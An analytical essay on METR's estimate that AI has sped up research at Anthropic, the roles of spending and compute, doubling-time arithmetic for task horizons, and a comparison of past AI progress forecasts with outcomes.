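Including unreleased models changes the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. The blogger thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

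Data from other companies show much less acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI found for the whole field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index and different periods, but it is a good reason not to apply the factor of 1.9 to the whole industry.

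Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is real, but removing the evidence leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the most important conclusions. METR admits that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

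Infobae lists other limits that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration.

### AI or money?

Anthropic might also be improving faster because it spends more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Higher revenue pays for more computation. If companies increased their computation faster than before, models could improve faster even without AI contributing to the research.

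METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, but the public report leaves out the data behind that conclusion. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the speed-up, but Rodriguez reports that METR thinks these causes can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

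In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up much less. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs, doing everything else instantly would only double its pace.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, took a less subjective approach in July. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, which is doubtful when agents write most of it. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

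Spending and AI also partly overlap as explanations, because agents cost money to run. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from about $1,500 in September. At that growth rate, the figure would be nearly $800,000 a day a year later, so spending can't grow like that for long. If much of the speed-up comes from running more agents rather than better ones, it should weaken when budgets stop growing so quickly.

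METR's estimates also leave open whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, which is below two. Applying the same 80% to the ends of METR's interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. thezvi reports that Cotra, who read both METR's report and Anthropic's policy, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. On the published numbers, the chance that it has is close to even, and the answer depends partly on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI.

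### When models speed up their own successors

We can expect a past trend to continue only if the causes of progress keep growing in roughly the same way. Until recently, people did nearly all AI research. If models do a growing share of it, each better model shortens the wait for the next, so the growth rate rises.

Suppose each doubling of the horizon takes q times as long as the one before, starting with a doubling time of D. The time for n doublings is then

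T = D(1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The next table starts from 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It compares steady growth with growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9) or 10% more (q = 1.1).

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doublings get shorter | Steady growth | Doublings get longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
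| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| About 20 working years (41,000 hours) | 10 | 23 months | 36 months | 57 months |

The choice of curve hardly matters for the working month, but for the most distant threshold the slowest forecast is almost three years later than the fastest. With q = 0.9, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 36 months, so the formula eventually predicts an infinite horizon. It would be a mistake to take this literally, but it shows why people who agree about today's models can disagree so much about 2029.

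We can't yet tell from the data which curve is right, because a 10% change per doubling would be hard to detect over only a few doublings with intervals as wide as METR's. New research ideas may become harder to find, and experiments need computation however fast the researchers are. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

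The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has looked for a measure that depends less on the shape of the horizon curve. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. They pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does, so they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, known as uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the uplift minus 1 and estimate how long that takes to double. If AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling would make them twice as fast and a second would make them three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, but it is much harder to measure than success on a fixed set of tasks, as METR's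 doubts about the staff polls show.

### Forecasts with a known outcome

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. It expected AI systems to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by that summer. The actual score was about 75%, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Another reader in the thread interpreted the scenario's fastest curve as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.2, released that December, had a 50% horizon of about six hours, judging by Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6, so its 80% horizon was probably an hour or a little more. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, found that the quantities it could measure had grown at about two-thirds of the predicted pace.

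Cotra made the opposite mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added a little in case growth had sped up. A few weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. By March she thought her forecast was much too low.

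The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
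| *AI 2027*, software test | 85% by summer 2025 | About 75% | Too fast, by 10 points |
| *AI 2027*, 80% horizon at the end of 2025 | 4 hours | 27 minutes to a little over an hour | Too fast, by a factor of about 3 to 9 |
| *AI 2027*, all measurable predictions for 2025 | The scenario's pace | About two-thirds of that pace | Too fast, by about half |
| Cotra, 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November | Too slow, by a factor of at least 1.7 |
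| FRI's median expert, benchmarks | Slower progress | Faster progress, in FRI's judgement | Too slow |
| Greenblatt, speed-up from AI in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too slow, if METR is right |
| *AI 2027*, speed-up from AI | 1.7 times, five months later than it came | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too slow by five months, if METR is right |

The last two rows are less certain than the others because the outcome is an estimate from one company. The last row's comparison with *AI 2027* comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which derived the factor of 1.7 from METR's report.

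Cotra's error looks modest when converted into time. A factor of 1.7 is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of growth at the recent pace. The error may still grow, because her forecast was for the end of December and Astra came out in early September.

### Forecasts that people have only revised

Many of the most quoted forecasts concern events that have not happened, so all we can say is which way the forecasters have moved.

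| Forecast | Earlier version | Later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January 2026) | Over 100 hours (March 2026) | Faster |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (August 2026) | Likely in 2027 (November 2026) | Earlier |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2031 (end of 2024) | October 2032 (July 2026) | Later |

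The date for Cotra's revised forecast is a few weeks away. If a model released at the end of December fell exactly on METR's trend, starting from 40 hours for Astra, its horizon would be about 85 hours. Her revised forecast would then be slightly too high, but much closer than her January one. METR may not be able to distinguish 85 hours from 100.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. His group says a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. Everyone who wrote the November update now expects this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says that many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier because the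 companies had been describing the same acceleration.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the median date for general AI moved later during a period in which benchmark scores rose quickly. These trends can both make sense because the Metaculus question requires a system to meet several demanding conditions at once, so rapid progress in programming may do little to bring the date closer. The July date also came before METR's report on Anthropic. FRI's experts gave a much later median date, 2050, assuming that general AI arrives this century. FRI requires it to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the two dates refer to different events.

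### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasts have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, while Cotra and FRI's experts underestimated progress. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for past errors would have improved Cotra's but made *AI 2027*'s benchmark predictions worse.

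*AI 2027* expected benchmark scores to rise faster than they did, but it seems to have expected AI to speed up research later than it did, judging by METR's estimate of the speedup. AI may help researchers substantially at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high. If the first explanation is right, benchmark scores are not a reliable way to predict when AI will begin to accelerate research.

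Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts predict far too fast a pace of progress, because data from OpenAI and Google show agents completing much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks. Cotra's forecast was too slow, but that doesn't conflict with Naam's argument, since she predicted a benchmark result. The argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher, which depend on agents doing real research. The AI Futures forecasters could reply that Anthropic's research has sped up even though its agents mostly assist people and rarely work alone.

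In November 2026, forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. These revisions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because most of the forecasters were responding to the same METR report, and none of the outsiders could see the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR has overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, the revised forecasts will probably all be too early.

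Some of these forecasts may never be clearly proved right or wrong. The AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and several rival companies supported him. If companies slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the slowdown caused the delay.
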